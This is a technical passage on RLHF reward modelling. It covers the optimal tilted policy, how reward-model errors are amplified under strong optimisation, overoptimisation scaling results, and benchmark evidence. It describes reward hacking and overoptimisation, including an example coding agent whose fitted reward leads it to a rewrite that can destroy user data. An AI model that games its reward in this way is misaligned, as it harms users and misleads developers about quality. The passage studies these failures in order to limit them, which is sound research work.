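The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the old one. The best policy is the one from which direct preference optimisation starts:

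$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

The reward can be written in terms of this policy as $\tau\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \tau\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\tau\log Z - \tau D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well as $\pi^*$.

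Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\tau}.$$

### Which errors change behaviour

This formula depends only on the reward gap, so the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt cancels. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\tau$. Since developers can try several values of $\tau$ and keep the one that works best, a reward scale that is wrong by the same factor everywhere does little harm.

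A scale that varies between prompts is harder to correct. For the judges with an inverse temperature of 2 on limericks and 0.5 on tax answers, setting $\tau$ to 1 has the same effect as setting it to 0.5 for limericks and 2 for tax answers. The assistant will therefore change its limericks much more than its tax answers for the same real improvement. Some training algorithms, such as GRPO, divide the rewards on each prompt by their spread. This removes the difference in scale, but it also magnifies trivial gaps when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good.

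| Error in the fitted reward | Effect on picking the best of several samples | Effect on training with a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A constant added on each prompt | None | None |
| Every reward doubled | None | Same as halving $\tau$ |
| A different scale on each prompt | None | A different $\tau$ on each prompt |
| Gaps of the wrong size but in the right order | None | The wrong mix of responses |
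| A bad response ranked first | The bad response wins whenever it is among the samples | The bad response becomes more common, especially when $\tau$ is small |

Sun and colleagues call a fitted reward order-consistent if it ranks any two responses the way the true reward does. Such a reward is enough to pick the best of several samples, so they suggest a simpler alternative to Bradley-Terry. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the opponent, and use the classifier's log odds as the reward. They also prove that if judges seldom make mistakes, a reward that agrees with nearly all the labels will usually agree with the true order. This doesn't guarantee good selection, because selection depends on the top of the ranking, where one bad response can matter more than thousands of correct rankings lower down.

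When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter too. Suppose a coding agent can apply a cautious fix, which is always worth 1, or rewrite the program, which is worth 2 nine times out of ten and −20 when it destroys the user's data. The rewrite is worth −0.2 on average, so the agent should choose the fix. Now suppose judges compare the three outcomes and click the wrong button once in a hundred comparisons. Data loss will win about 1% of the time however bad it is, so training will put its reward only 4 or 5 units below the others, at about −3. The fitted reward ranks all three outcomes correctly, but it gives the rewrite an average value of 1.5, so the agent chooses the rewrite.

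### A rare response with a high reward

Suppose the starting model gives response A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. Their fitted rewards are 1, 0 and 5. The rewards for A and B are correct, but C's true reward is −5, making it the worst response. The formula gives the following policies.

| | A | B | C | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
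| $\tau = 2$ | 61.7% | 37.4% | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 67.7% | 24.9% | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 14.1% | 1.9% | 84.0% | 4.34 | −4.06 |

Weak optimisation helps, because it mostly moves probability from B to A. Stronger optimisation raises the fitted reward further but makes the assistant worse. When $\tau$ is 1, training multiplies the odds of C over B by $e^5$, or about 148. Halving $\tau$ squares that factor, to about 22,000.

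The developer would hardly notice the error beforehand. If she draws pairs of responses from the starting model, only about one pair in 500 includes C, or one in 250 if she discards pairs of identical responses. Ranking C first instead of last therefore lowers accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point. It also raises the average training loss by only about 0.009, because, as Pukdee and colleagues showed, the loss weights each pair's error by how often judges see the pair. Guessing would give an average loss of 0.69. In a data set of 1,000 pairs, the chance that C never appears is about one in seven.

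Best-of-several selection has the same problem when the number of samples is large. C appears in 1.6% of sets of 16 samples and 63% of sets of 1,000, and it is selected whenever it appears.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes this kind of training as an exponential tilt of the starting model and proves that it can amplify errors when the learned reward departs from true quality. In his analysis, training on even an accurate reward can be a drawback if the developer's objectives change later, because it has concentrated the assistant on one fixed weighting of them.

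### What a low error guarantees

If the fitted reward has low average error on the starting model's responses, it still has low average error on the new policy's responses as long as training doesn't change the policy too much. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the reward's error on the starting model's responses, and suppose training makes no response more than $m$ times as likely as before. Each response's contribution to the average error then grows by a factor of at most $m$, so the average error on the new policy's responses is at most $m\varepsilon$.

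Among policies within the limit, the one with the highest fitted reward has a true reward within $2m\varepsilon$ of the best, because the fitted reward can be at most $m\varepsilon$ too high for that policy and at most $m\varepsilon$ too low for the best one.

With a drift penalty, $m$ is at most $e^{R/\tau}$, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest fitted rewards. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, because C's error is 10 and its probability is 0.1%. When $\tau$ is 1, the upper limit on the average error after training is 1.5, and the actual error is 0.74. When $\tau$ is 0.5, the limit is 220, which is too high to be useful to the developer.

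For a given $\tau$ and range of rewards, a small enough error is therefore safe. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, no error above zero is safe for every data set, because all of the error could come from one rare response that training then makes common. A developer seldom knows $\varepsilon$ for real responses, only how often the reward model ranks held-out pairs correctly. This is weaker evidence, because a misranked pair counts as one mistake whether the reward is wrong by 0.1 or by 10.

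### Overoptimisation

In the example, the fitted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured it using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined beyond some point. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but didn't find a simple rule for its effect.

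Aouad and colleagues propose one. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The largest of $N$ draws from a bell curve is typically about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses. After a certain point, the comparisons contain no more information for further optimisation to use. The developer should therefore let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of $M$. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by less than 40%.

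In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and they trained much smaller reward models on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. For each, they recorded the highest gold reward reached by selecting from up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. This is good evidence that returns to more data shrink fast. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0% and the experiments used no human judgements.

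Their theory also suggests that the decline happens because ordinary training doesn't allow for what the comparisons leave unknown. In their proof that a developer can come close to the limit, the fitted reward of each response is its average true reward given all the comparisons. This average already allows for the unknowns, so optimising it can't lower the true reward on average. With such a fit, C would start near the average for unfamiliar responses and reach 5 only after winning many comparisons.

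Later work has found overoptimisation beyond the original setting. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in reinforcement learning, direct preference optimisation and selection from samples, sometimes before training has gone through the data once.

The exponential formula describes where training would end up, but real runs can stop far short of that point. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with $\tau$ at 0.005 on rewards divided by their standard deviation. At the formula's optimum, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one by nearly 500 million. After 200 steps, the model had moved about a quarter as far as the formula implies for small changes. The model's initial speed didn't depend on $\tau$, so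 in a short run the number of steps may limit optimisation more than the penalty does.

Wang and colleagues wanted to predict what a change to the reward model would do before paying for a training run. For a small change $\Delta r$ in the reward, the average amount of a feature $f$, such as the number of headers, should change by roughly

$$\kappa \times \text{the average over prompts of } \operatorname{Cov}(f, \Delta r),$$

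where the covariance is taken among responses to the same prompt. At the optimum $\kappa$ is $1/\tau$, and early in training it depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. A feature therefore becomes more common if the responses that have it gain reward, even if they gain it for some other reason.

They tested this by training reward models to value headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than before. They left out two of these edits because they made responses run on to the length limit. For the rest, the covariance predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast. It explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, lists and length. A more obvious predictor, based on how far the score drops when someone deletes the feature, explained 50%. It missed nearly all of the change in length because nobody had edited the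 reward for length. Longer responses gained reward because they also had more headers.

The same method worked only briefly for the difference between the fitted reward and a gold reward from stronger models. Over steps 20 to 30, it ranked six edits almost perfectly by their effect on this difference, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, so a developer who chose an edit after 30 steps would have chosen badly. It is unclear how common such reversals are, because all the runs used one small model and the reversal didn't occur when the researchers replaced the whole reward model with one of three better ones.

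### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good assistant?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of pairs or small sets of responses. Evidence so far indicates that this works well when the reward model is used to select among responses, but poorly when it is used for reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses. In the first test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The second test used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models with very low scores produced weak assistants, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the assistant, because their base model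 or training prompts differed from the assistant's.

The difference makes sense because selecting from 16 samples keeps the assistant close to its starting model, with a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, so responses like C seldom come up, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing which responses the reward model has to judge. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which affects training. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that the spread of a reward model's scores on the assistant's own responses matters as well as its accuracy.

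In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), mostly from the AI company StepFun, compared two reward models that write critiques and that scored within 0.7 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. An assistant trained with one kept improving, while an assistant trained with the other collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, even though its reward rose steadily.

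Across the reward models tested, benchmark accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained assistant. A stricter score, which counted a choice as correct only if the critique gave the right reasons, correlated 0.92 to 0.96. Correlations that high probably won't hold generally, because the comparison included only a handful of reward models and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which reasons were right. But the collapse is hard to dismiss as noise, and critiques based on superficial features are a plausible cause.

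*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the assistants trained with them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly than other benchmarks' scores with results in both response selection and reinforcement learning.

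### Preference rewards beside other rewards

Developers no longer use only preference rewards. For mathematics and code, they can often use a verifiable reward, which comes from a program that checks the answer or runs the tests. Lai and colleagues write that learning from human preferences "remains indispensable" in subjective domains, where no such check exists.

They trained an assistant on prompts from Chatbot Arena, using their best reward model. The assistant's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 26.5 to 60.2, but its scores fell slightly on a coding test, from 50.8 to 49.4, and on a set of competition mathematics problems, from 77.6 to 76.5.

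The kinds of reward also overlap. Lai and colleagues trained some reward models with a verifiable reward, which was 1 if the model's choice matched the recorded preference and 0 otherwise. For others, the reward also required a second language model to confirm that the reward model's critique covered the main reasons in a reference judgement. Assistants trained with the reward models that had the stricter reward scored about two points higher on average at both sizes tested.

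Reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues list filtering training data and choosing among responses when a user asks a question. They also note reports that simpler methods, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model, often work better.

### Matching the remedy to the error

Developers have three main ways to limit the damage from a wrong reward. They can collect new comparisons of the trained assistant's responses, increase the drift penalty, or use a pessimistic reward that marks responses down when the reward model is uncertain about them.

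| Error | New comparisons | Larger drift penalty | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare bad response has a high reward | Judges can correct it once it becomes common | Keeps it rare | Lowers its reward, if the model is uncertain |
| A common response has too high a reward because of too few labels | Judges can correct it | Helps only a little | Helps only a little |
| The reward tracks length instead of correctness | Judges can correct it, if they check the facts | Slows the change | Helps if uncertainty is higher for unusually long responses |
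| Judges can't see the flaw | No help | Slows the change | No help |

New comparisons are the most direct remedy for a response like C. When $\tau$ is 1, about 140 of every thousand new pairs from the trained assistant would include C, compared with two before training. Judges who see that it is bad would soon bring its reward down. The next round of training may then favour another overrated response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the assistant learns from samples of its own changing behaviour, so the reward model always has to score responses that differ from the ones in its data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Wolf and colleagues showing that overoptimisation continues even when developers repeat the whole procedure.

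The developer can increase the drift penalty without collecting new labels. Raising $\tau$ from 1 to 2 cuts C's share from 7.4% to 0.9%, but optimisation then also moves less probability from B to A. The penalty protects only against overrated responses that the starting model rarely gives. If the fitted reward of B were 2 instead of 0, and C's were correct, the assistant would give B 62% of the time even when $\tau$ is 2. The developer could easily find that error by collecting more comparisons of the original kind, because the starting model often gives B.

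Pessimism restrains the assistant only where there is little evidence. Suppose the reward model estimates C's reward at 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and the developer subtracts two standard deviations. C's reward becomes −1, and when $\tau$ is 1 its share falls to 0.02%. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues in support. If the data cover the right responses well enough, a policy trained on a pessimistic reward can succeed where one trained on the best-fitting reward fails.

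The uncertainty is hard to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that developers often use ensembles for this, and an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. Pessimism also has a drawback when the reward is right. If C had really been an excellent answer that the starting model rarely produced, the same subtraction would have stopped the assistant from learning it.
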